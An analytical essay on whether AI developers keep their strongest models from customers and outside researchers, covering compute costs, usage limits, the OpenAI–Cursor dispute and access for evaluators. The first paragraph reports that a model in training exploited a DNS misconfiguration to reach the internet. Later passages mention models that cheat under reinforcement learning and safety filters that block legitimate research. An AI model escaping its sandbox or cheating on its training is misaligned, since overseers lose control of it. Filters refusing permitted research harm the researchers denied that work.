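In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model still in training exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for customers.

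The cost in chips was modest. If OpenAI had left idle a cluster as large as the one that trained Astra, it would have lost about

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 11 days = 26.4 million chip-hours.

At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $80 million. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, so 11 days without sales would have cost it about $1.2 billion. Stopping research was much cheaper than stopping sales, but it delayed OpenAI's next models, and a company that saw itself in a close race would care more about that delay than about the $80 million. OpenAI may also have used the chips for smaller models or for customers instead of leaving them idle, but it hasn't published how it divided them.

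The pauses also don't show that OpenAI gave research a low priority in general. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and two weeks about 4%. When OpenAI moved paused Astra work to the stricter environments, it started with safety and alignment, so work on new capabilities waited longest, but only until the move was complete. Accounts differ on when normal work resumed. OpenAI said the stop ended on 1 October, while Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that the company had "only recently" resumed, after cutting off internet access for models in training. The runs may not all have restarted at the same time.

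OpenAI was also acting partly under outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company later in the autumn, alleging that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control over its models and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A company that expects lawsuits and regulation has reason to stop training after an accident, however much it values its chips.

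Anthropic's delay is harder to assess because its spokesperson mentioned it to Mills in one sentence, without naming the model or saying how long the delay lasted. Delaying pre-training holds back the developer's own researchers as much as its customers, since neither has a model to use yet.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November, two days before Mills's account appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He would measure this by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains. Developers usually report its logarithm. For a text of N tokens that the model hasn't seen in training,

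log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted everything with certainty would score 0. Converting a score back with e^(−score) gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token. The table does this for the figures that The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) takes from his essay and for one that Microsoft published in response, assuming natural logarithms.

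| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose. The differences in score look small, but Pachocki says OpenAI's models began solving open problems one after another once the company moved to a model at about 0.76. He thinks a similarly sudden change is plausible in AI research. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, argues that clever ideas lower the score and that models with lower scores are better at having clever ideas. He worries that a race to repeat this cycle could produce models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki wants developers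 to commit to not going below an agreed score until they reach some concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

Such a limit would apply to internal models as well as public ones, because a company that kept to it wouldn't train the stronger model at all. Under the internal-only idea, the strongest models would exist but only the developer would use them. The limit would also make some of a developer's planned research pointless, since it couldn't train a stronger base model, and serving customers would become a better use for those chips. A company that meant to win by keeping its best model to itself and racing ahead would have little reason to propose this.

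OpenAI risks little by proposing the limits until others agree to them. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He did accept one immediate disadvantage, which is that the published scores give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

Perplexity has weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki lists most of them himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test on different texts, a score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's progress came mostly from work after pre-training,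 including using reinforcement learning to teach models step-by-step reasoning. A developer that had reached the limit on perplexity could therefore keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, the technique that Mills's sources blamed for models that cheat. Pachocki mentions "other measurements" alongside perplexity, but he would need a good measure of progress after pre-training.

Altman supported the proposal. Microsoft published its own score, which is directly comparable only because Microsoft has OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. No other developer has agreed to a limit. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores, but he notes that securities law restricts what it can say during the quiet period after its share sale, which runs until 14 December. Shareholders might also sue if it released an important figure that was missing from its prospectus.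 Its silence so far is therefore weak evidence that it opposes the idea. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that Dario Amodei's September call to "pace the frontier" "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which suggests the call was not a promise to hold models back.

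## Usage limits, prices and the end of Cursor's access

A developer can also take compute back from its customers without withdrawing any model, by giving each subscriber less usage, raising prices, or closing a product that uses a lot of chips. Under the break-even rule, a developer that wanted more compute for research would do these things long before it stopped selling its best model. The table lists the main cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 and what outsiders can tell about how the chips were used afterward.

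| When | What customers lost | Who lost most | Where the chips went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the API | Software firms that had built on it | Unknown, possibly research |
| 28 August 2025 | Claude subscriptions without a weekly cap | People running Claude day and night | Unknown, probably other customers |
| Early 2026 | Use of Claude subscriptions inside other companies' coding tools | Users of those tools | Unknown |
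| Late March 2026 | OpenAI's Sora video generator | All its users | Unknown |
| From 26 March 2026 | Part of the Claude allowance at peak hours | Subscribers on the cheaper plans | Almost certainly other customers |

### Limits on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic at first limited its subscribers with an allowance that reset every five hours. Programmers could use up every allowance around the clock, and some did. In a notice of 28 July 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Even if that usage cost Anthropic only a tenth of its list price, Anthropic spent at least ten times the customer's fee.

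A month later Anthropic added two weekly caps, one for all models together and one for Claude Opus 4, then its largest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025), the company expected subscribers to get 40 to 80 hours a week with the smaller Sonnet 4. Anyone who ran a single session for all 168 hours of the week would therefore lose at least half of that time. Anthropic estimated that the caps would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Developers complained to VentureBeat that the company was punishing many people for what a few had done.

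Anthropic attributed the caps to "unprecedented demand" for its coding tool, Claude Code, the cost of its heaviest users, and account sharing. It didn't mention research. The computing power freed by the caps probably went to other customers, but some may have gone to research, since Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and the research share of that pool grew over the following year.

The limits of 26 March 2026 are easier to interpret because they applied only from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. During those hours, subscribers used up their five-hour allowance faster than before, while the weekly caps stayed the same. Anthropic attributed the change to growing demand and estimated that about 7% of users would hit a limit they hadn't hit before, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). Subscribers could avoid the change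 by moving long jobs to the evening, which makes sense if Anthropic was short of chips only in the morning. In October 2025, it had also paused training on its Amazon chips in the mornings to make room for customers.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on the top Max plan would notice a difference. A company rationing usage by how much customers pay would do the same, because the top plan costs about ten times as much as Pro.

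Meanwhile, from 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour allowance outside the weekday peak (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). If it had valued an hour of computing time more for research than for subscribers at every time of day, it would have given the spare hours to researchers. The promotion is only mild evidence that it didn't, because the two-week offer may just have been a way to win customers and teach them to avoid the peak.

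The peak limits seem to have eased within weeks. AI Fix Hub's troubleshooting page *Claude Throttling and Slow Responses During Peak Hours* dates their partial removal for Pro and Max subscribers to 6 May. The source isn't strong, but the date fits the idea that a chip shortage caused the limits, because Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre that month.

Anthropic also stopped subscribers from using their flat-fee plans inside other companies' coding tools. Thorsten Ball, who has an interest in the matter because he works on a competing tool, Amp, wrote that many people then realised $200 a month had never been the real price of the tokens. Users who wanted to keep their tools had to pay by the token, so the rule may have affected Anthropic's revenue per chip more than the number of chips customers used.

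### Products and models taken off sale

OpenAI has come closest to saying that it withdrew a model to make room for research. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a very large model that cost $150 per million output tokens in the API. It warned at launch that it might not keep the model there, because it had to balance supporting existing abilities against building future models. In April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API, and it did so on 14 July. By then it was saying that the newer GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks at a much lower cost. Both reasons could be true, since few customers are likely to have paid GPT-4.5's price for long, and a huge model with few users wastes chip time.

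OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March 2026, the same week that Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits. Generating video takes a great deal of computing, so the closure must have freed chips. But OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its compute, and those chips could have gone to research, to ChatGPT or to customers who write code. A company short of chips would close a product like Sora even if it put no extra value on research, as long as other customers paid more for the same chip time.

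### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in. Programmers liked it partly because they could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor for months.

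The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. The company added that it had only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it felt a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra.

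Scarce computing power can't explain OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor. OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, co-founder Michael Truell said, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI also invited the affected programmers to keep using its models as direct customers. They could enter their own API key in Cursor or install OpenAI's Codex extension there, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Either way, they would have used about as many of OpenAI's chips as before.

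Distillation is a better explanation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, and SpaceX was building a competing model with Cursor, which handled that output. Cursor was unusually well placed to learn from it. In May, Abramovitch (2026) had pointed out in a forum essay, *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, that Cursor can see which suggested changes its users accept and train its own models on that record.

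The cutoff would have given OpenAI only partial protection, though, because programmers with their own keys would still have brought its answers into SpaceX's editor. It would more reliably have made OpenAI's models less convenient in Cursor than in Codex. A personal key doesn't work with Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or command-line tool, and heavy users would have faced a separate bill. The market research firm IDC took this view in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), calling model access a "competitive instrument" and predicting that Codex would gain. Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

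OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. If OpenAI kept to its August notice in the meantime, Cursor went without Astra for about three months after the model's launch.

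OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around how customers may use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made it possible. This supports the distillation explanation, because a company worried about its outputs would settle for better protection of them. If OpenAI's main aim had been to steer programmers to Codex, putting its best public model into a rival's editor would have defeated that aim. But neither company has published the protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that the financial terms are also secret.

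OpenAI may also have changed its mind for financial reasons. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own share sale and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would become a big customer of its data centres. Anthropic was already such a customer, reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month.

### Selling products instead of models

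Programmers who lost OpenAI's models in Cursor would still have had them in Codex. Some observers expect this to become the general pattern, with developers selling finished products but not access to the models behind them. The Big Technology newsletter essay *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued this in July 2026, a month before OpenAI's notice.

The essay argues that a developer's best strategy depends on its lead. A company far ahead should sell its model at a high markup, because nobody can undercut it. If several companies are level, competition pushes down the price of models, and the profit goes to whoever has the best products and the compute to run them. The essay places OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with a narrow lead over perhaps five other companies. It suggests they may do best to keep their newest model to themselves and use it to build software that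 competitors can't match with last year's technology. Both already sell products of their own, such as Claude Code, Claude Design and a ChatGPT app with Codex built in.

This argument doesn't depend on scarce chips. A finished product needs serving compute just as the API does, so switching from the API to a product frees no compute for research. The switch would still widen the model access gap, because outsiders could use the model only for tasks the product allowed.

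The essay's premise that the lead is narrow somewhat weakens its argument. A customer who loses access to the best model can buy a nearly equal one from a rival, and the developer would give up its API sales for products that stay ahead for only a few months. The essay concedes that withholding would probably "demolish" API revenue just as both companies were preparing to sell shares. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, though some of that is for use of Anthropic's own products. Altman also rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying that he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands. OpenAI has since put Astra in the API, and the new SpaceX deal extends it to a competitor's product.

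The strategy is more plausible for narrow uses. A developer could sell its best coding model to everyone but offer a version tuned for legal work, for example, only through its own legal software. Customers would have trouble noticing that the tuned version was withheld, because they would never have had it.

### Using the model to make money directly

Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, describes a developer that stops selling its best model for certain purposes and competes in those industries itself. He thinks developers will run out of investors willing to fund losses, can't cut research without falling behind, and can't raise prices much because open models catch up within 6 to 12 months. In his view, that leaves them to make money by using the model in-house.

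His main example is trading, where an advantage loses value as more people have it. Suppose that a gap in prices between two exchanges is worth 1% on $100 million of trade a year. A firm that alone knows about it earns $1 million. When a second firm finds it, the two compete, the gap narrows to perhaps 0.5%, and they share $500,000. If the total is inversely proportional to the number of firms, n, then an advantage worth V to one firm is worth

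V/n in total and V/n² to each.

A developer that sold the same trading ability to ten firms could therefore collect at most a tenth of V in fees, even if it took their entire profit. By keeping the ability to itself, it could earn all of V.

The formula applies where one user's gain is another's loss. But two drug companies that use the same model on different diseases both benefit, and so do two software firms with different products. More users in those industries create more total value, and the developer can charge each of them.

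One reader of the essay objected that shopping centre owners rent out their units when they could run the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that shops have thin margins and need skills a landlord lacks, while trading has huge margins and AI companies already employ many former traders. Another reader took no view on trading but thought that AI executives lacked the skills to run a drug company, and expected them to build software businesses first. Abramovitch admits that the models aren't yet good enough to trade unsupervised, and a model that quotes a bad price loses money to the first trader who notices.

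The size of the trading market also limits how far trading could replace sales. Abramovitch puts the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would need about a third of all trading revenue to replace what its customers pay. He estimates that within a year a developer could build a trading business earning at least $1 billion, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's sales. Developers would be more likely to add such a business than to give up sales for it. Abramovitch expects much the same, with the public getting second-best models or models that lack the skills needed for trading.

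The financial pressure Abramovitch started from has also weakened since May. One reader replied at the time that Anthropic was probably already covering its running costs, and could move research chips to customers within months if it needed a profit. Its prospectus later showed an operating profit for the second quarter. Another reader argued that developers could keep raising money at a loss by going public. Abramovitch thought this possible but unlikely for sums in the trillions, and Anthropic has since sold shares. He takes Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology company, as an early sign of the strategy, but Anthropic could own a drug developer and still sell its models to others.

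### Why the best tools can cost more while prices fall

In November 2025 Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, forecast that most programmers would be priced out of the best AI coding tools. Prices were falling quickly at the time, but the two trends don't conflict, because a programmer pays for finished work and a price list shows only the price of a token:

cost of a job = price per token × tokens used.

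In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, as the software developer Allen Pike noted in *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent*. The same jobs with o3 then cost a fifth as much. But a new tool that uses ten times as many tokens per job, because it reads more of the code, tests its work and tries again, costs twice as much per job as the old one did before the cut. Six days after the cut, Cursor introduced a $200-a-month plan.

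LeadDev reported in April 2026 that programmers who relied on Claude often had to pay for API use on top of a subscription. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia, a professor at the Central European University, told the site that vendors' price increases weren't arbitrary, because coding tools now use far more tokens than before.

Early coding assistants completed a line or two, and spending ten times as much on them brought almost no extra benefit. A programmer can now run many agents at once and keep the best result, so those with the largest budgets get the best tools. The price of the best model also rose for a while. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026), and $50 for the stronger Fable 5, while OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6.

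Higher spending creates a gap between a developer's staff and outsiders even when both use the same model. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike quotes OpenAI engineers who start speculative jobs and throw away the failures because the cost to them is "near zero", but adds that this holds only if your tokens are free. The company still bears a cost because each job occupies chips that could serve a customer, but the engineer never sees a bill. A small firm has to decide whether each attempt is worth the money.

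Falling prices are nonetheless the main evidence against the idea that developers are pulling back from customers. In September 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 20% below Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made some workloads cheaper. If customers use 2% less for every 1% rise in price, as the break-even example hypothetically assumes, a 20% price cut would increase use by about 56%. Even if Opus 5.5 needed a fifth less computing power per token, serving it would take 25% more in total. A developer trying to free chips for its researchers would have left the price unchanged and kept the saved computing power.

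ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. A developer that valued research above almost any sale would drop these free users first. OpenAI still serves them, although the user count doesn't show which model they get or how much they can use it.

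## Independent forecasters, evaluators and safety researchers

Most customers who lose access to a developer's best model can buy a rival's, which is usually nearly as good. Nonprofits that forecast AI progress, test models for dangers or look for ways to make them safe have a harder problem, because they are trying to keep up with the developers themselves. The more a developer's internal model outperforms those outsiders can buy, the further behind these groups fall.

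### What a three-month delay would cost

In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Anthropic's 105-day delay with Mythos falls within that range. Nardo uses estimates of future uplift from a simulation called the AI Futures model to compare insiders with outsiders who use models three or six months older. In the table, the insiders' advantage is their uplift divided by the outsiders'.

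| Date and stage in the simulation | Insiders' uplift | Uplift 3 months behind | Insiders' advantage | Uplift 6 months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI fully automates coding | 2.8× | 2× | 1.4 | 1.5× | 1.9 |
| February 2029: AI matches top human experts | 84× | 9× | 9.3 | 3.3× | 25 |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 20 | 9× | 190 |

Nardo marked the outsiders' figures for June 2028 as guesses. In February 2029, a software project that takes a year without AI would take an insider just over four days and an outsider nearly six weeks.

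The delay costs more each time because uplift doubles faster and faster. If it doubles every d months, a delay of δ months gives insiders an advantage of

2^(δ/d).

In the spring of 2028 uplift doubles about every six months, so a three-month delay leaves outsiders half a doubling behind, a factor of about 1.4. Between November 2028 and February 2029 uplift rises from 9 to 84, which is more than three doublings. Over the next three months it doubles more than four times, or about once every three weeks. A developer would have to release its models within about ten days in that last period to keep the insiders' advantage at 1.4.

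### How much depends on a fast takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI systems will automate coding and when they will become much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. These dates are very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter moves the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI systems can complete takes less progress than the last. METR's researcher thinks nobody can measure task length well enough to determine its value.

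A later start by itself would only shift the rows of the table. The insiders' advantage depends on how fast AI improves after coding is automated, and METR's simpler model doesn't cover that period. Nardo's table allows 11 months between automated coding and superintelligence. When the AI Futures model came out, two of the people behind it, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave medians of a year and a half and two years for the same period. Both expected faster progress than the simulation produced. With Lifland's settings, its middle run took five years.

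Stretching the table's curve over two years to fit these slower forecasts would reduce the advantage insiders get from a three-month delay from 9.3 to about 2.8 when AI matches top experts, and from 20 to about 4 at superintelligence. Over five years, the figures would be 1.5 and 1.7. The table therefore describes an unusually fast takeoff. At most stages of a slower one, a three-month delay would be a nuisance, and outsiders could make up much of the difference by hiring.

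### Coding uplift and other kinds of work

The table also measures uplift in software research, which is what developers do. Nardo warns that it probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on work where AI helps less. A policy analyst, for example, has to interview officials, wait for replies and persuade people in meetings, and a better model does little to speed that up.

Suppose that AI can speed up a share s of a job by a factor U, and the rest goes at its old pace. The whole job then goes

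1 / ((1 − s) + s/U)

times faster. The next table applies this to the uplift figures above and gives the advantage of insiders over outsiders who are three months behind.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | June 2028 | February 2029 | May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.4 | 9.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Half | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If even a tenth of the job stays slow, the insiders' advantage stays below 2, and it shrinks again once both sides spend nearly all their time on the slow part. Someone who runs experiments on models all day is close to the top row, and most policy analysts are probably closer to the bottom row.

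The calculation assumes that the slow share stays fixed, but a model much better than any human might take over some of the interviews and meetings, and people would also drop slow tasks in favour of fast ones. The calculation also leaves out how much the outsiders' workload could grow. If a developer produces new models and methods many times faster than before, evaluators have that much more to check, which is a bigger problem than being 10% slower than an insider at the same job.

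### A check from forecasting

Forecasting resembles the work many of these outsiders do, and public scores are available for both older and newer models. On ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, models estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. It also adjusts for question difficulty.

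Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the best models' forecasting scores, where lower is better, improved by about 0.016 a year. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, scored 0.081. Models improved faster, by 0.036 a year, on questions taken from prediction markets when they couldn't see the market's price. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, puts progress at about 0.9 points a month on the platform's peer score, which compares forecasters by how much probability they gave to the actual outcome. These rates can be used to estimate roughly how much forecasting accuracy outside users lose when a developer delays releasing a model.

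| Test | Progress of the best models | Lost with a model 3 months old | Lost with a model 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions | 0.016 a year | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| ForecastBench, market questions without the price | 0.036 a year | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Metaculus peer score | 0.9 points a month | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Most of these losses are small. A forecaster who is equally confident about every question and right exactly as often as she claims is right 88.5% of the time if her Brier score is 0.102. With a model three months older she would be right 87.9% of the time, and with one six months older, 87.4%. On Metaculus, someone who would give the right answer a probability of 60% with the newest model would give it about 58% with one three months old.

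Individual releases don't follow the trend closely, either. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus ran dozens of simple bots with the same prompt. The bot using o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, averaged 8.46 points, and the one using GPT-5.2, released eight months later, averaged 8.62. The bot using GPT-5.1, which is slightly older than GPT-5.2, came first with 11.32. The margins of error were three to four points either way, so a tournament of about 300 questions is too small to reliably detect a delay of a few months.

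Good tools can make up for an older model. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with extra software to search the news and combine several forecasts beat the plain versions by 5 to 11 points. The review equates this gain with about nine months of model progress. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives a more direct comparison. xAI entered an early preview of its own Grok 4.20, gave it search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, an outside company, used OpenAI's publicly available o3 and GPT-5 with a more elaborate process. The two tied for second place behind the superforecasters. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi had the top AI system, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. At least in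 forecasting, a company without any internal model has kept up with developers that have them.

ForecastBench makes older models look better than they are, because entrants usually see the market's price on market questions, and that price already reflects most of what a good forecaster would know. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The benchmark's own basic models scored about 52 on an index where always answering "50%" earns 50, and about 68 when they could see the price. Cassi's system also checks its forecasts against the price, which improved its score by nearly 0.01, equivalent to about seven months of progress. An outsider with an old model therefore does well when a market price is available. But few questions that matter to AI policy have a market, and for those without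 one, the faster rate in the table's second row is the better guide.

The check covers single judgements about the near future. It can't measure what a stronger model adds when thousands of copies run experiments, which is the source of the simulation's large uplifts. Progress may also be speeding up. In the spring of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters by 20 points per question. In early 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, within the margin of error. At that rate, a three-month delay would lower scores by about six points, twice the figure in the table, although better tools explain part of the bots' gain.

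AI forecasters may lose more from not knowing what developers have than from not being able to use it. They can still reason well with last quarter's model, but not about a model whose existence is secret. A METR researcher suggests that even rough estimates of uplift (how much AI speeds up research) would narrow the range of timelines far better than the length of tasks AI can complete. The best evidence on uplift comes from inside the developers, and little of it is published. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads is a rare exception.

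### What outsiders could use in 2026

The replies to Nardo's post, mostly from people describing their own work, give a partial picture of access in the summer of 2026. The Forethought researcher whom Fable 5 blocked had been using it for about five days and was sure that neither the hacking filters nor the AI research filters were responsible. The biology filter probably caused some of the refusals. Another reader asked about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain has had too little training for its size, and the older Opus model answered instead of Fable. Someone who tried to reproduce this found that Fable explained the paper without trouble until it mentioned spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells. The same topic caused no interruption in the API or Claude Code.

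False alarms like these take a researcher a few minutes each, and the older model still answers. Hidden limits do more harm. Before Anthropic made the limits on AI research visible, one researcher stopped using Fable for work on model designs in case it was quietly giving worse answers. A researcher who works on AI control (getting useful work from a model that might be untrustworthy) wrote that the hacking filters had become "a huge issue", even on Opus 4.8.

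Evaluators need models without these filters, because otherwise they measure the filter instead of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, didn't have access to Fable 5 without its strict limits on AI research. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but Nardo knows of no outside group that can use the best internal models for its own research. A METR researcher wrote that working under Fable's safeguards all the time "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D", but didn't say whether METR had to do so.

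METR's silence on this started an argument in the replies. Nardo thought evaluators have reason to keep special access quiet, since disclosing it makes them a target for hackers and leads other groups to pester the developer for the same access. Another reader answered that developers can easily refuse, and that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. The second view seems stronger when the model is already on sale. Outsiders can't judge an evaluation of Fable's research abilities without knowing whether the filters were on, although the METR researcher said METR's reports always name the version it tested.

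The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluators should get model versions with minimal safeguards, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days instead of weeks before a release. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they ran out of allowance before finishing large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies giving them access voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side". Testing costs are also rising. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder hacking test that would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

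Access used to be more informal. Around 2023, according to two of the replies, outside researchers could get GPT-4's base model, the version before reinforcement learning, by messaging someone at OpenAI. Few wanted it, because it was much less useful than the finished model. OpenAI was less willing to share finished models that lacked refusals.

Scarce compute explains little of this. Nardo thinks outsiders could eventually spend billions of dollars on AI labour. At the average price of $6.80 per dollar of compute, spending $2 billion a year on Claude would use about $300 million of compute, less than 2% of what Anthropic was using in the first half of 2026. Evaluators use far less than that. The cap on a shared test connection may come from a shortage of chips in the weeks before a launch, but it could equally be a developer's default setting. Developers add the filters because they worry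 about misuse and, in the case of AI research, about helping competitors. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who gets the strongest models.

### Whether the strongest models will stay on sale

Nardo guessed there was about a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. Nardo counted a model as on general sale only if anyone could buy tokens, so a special deal giving the drug company Pfizer access to a future Claude 6 wouldn't qualify. The suggested test was whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, could use the model.

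In response to the objection that developers need better models to keep their revenue growing, Nardo had pointed to other sources of money. Another reader suggested that developers could keep improving and distilling a model built on an older pre-training run. Customers would see products get better and cheaper every few months without ever getting the largest new model. OpenBrain does roughly this with Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027*.

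The objection has held up better so far. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale within five months of the post, and Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments to pay for. Nardo also made a stronger claim, that AI systems better than human researchers will more likely than not stay off general sale until superintelligence arrives. There is no public evidence for or against that yet, because nobody has announced such a system.

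### Who does the safety work

One reply to Nardo argues that most safety research will take place outside the leading company when that research matters most. Someone who works on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind today will probably not be at whichever company is ahead by then. If the three were equally likely to lead, two out of three such employees would be elsewhere, as would the independent groups. Even staff at the leading company might lose access to its best model if the company restricts it to a small team working in secret.

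A company's share of safety researchers can understate its share of safety work, though, if it has better models. Suppose that 20% of safety researchers are at the leading company. If their model gives them an advantage of 1.4, they do about a quarter of the work. If it gives them an advantage of 9.3, as in February 2029 in the table, they do 70% of it. So the claim that most safety work will happen outside holds only if outsiders get comparable models. This is the best argument for giving them access, and it explains why Nardo thinks access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff.

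The argument is weaker for people at the trailing companies, who have strong models of their own, so Nardo leaves them out. The independent groups are fewer and have no model of their own to fall back on.

The same reply predicts that technical changes will make it easier to give outsiders access. As developers hire more people and trust each one less, they will want internal systems that stay safe even if an employee is malicious. Such systems can also serve outside researchers. This seems plausible for the risk of theft, but a company might still not want outsiders to use the model.

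### Open models as a fallback

Outsiders who can't use the best models could use open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded model, add filters to it or cap its use. Researchers can also fine-tune it and look inside it, so people who study how models work may be better off with it than with paid access to a stronger one.

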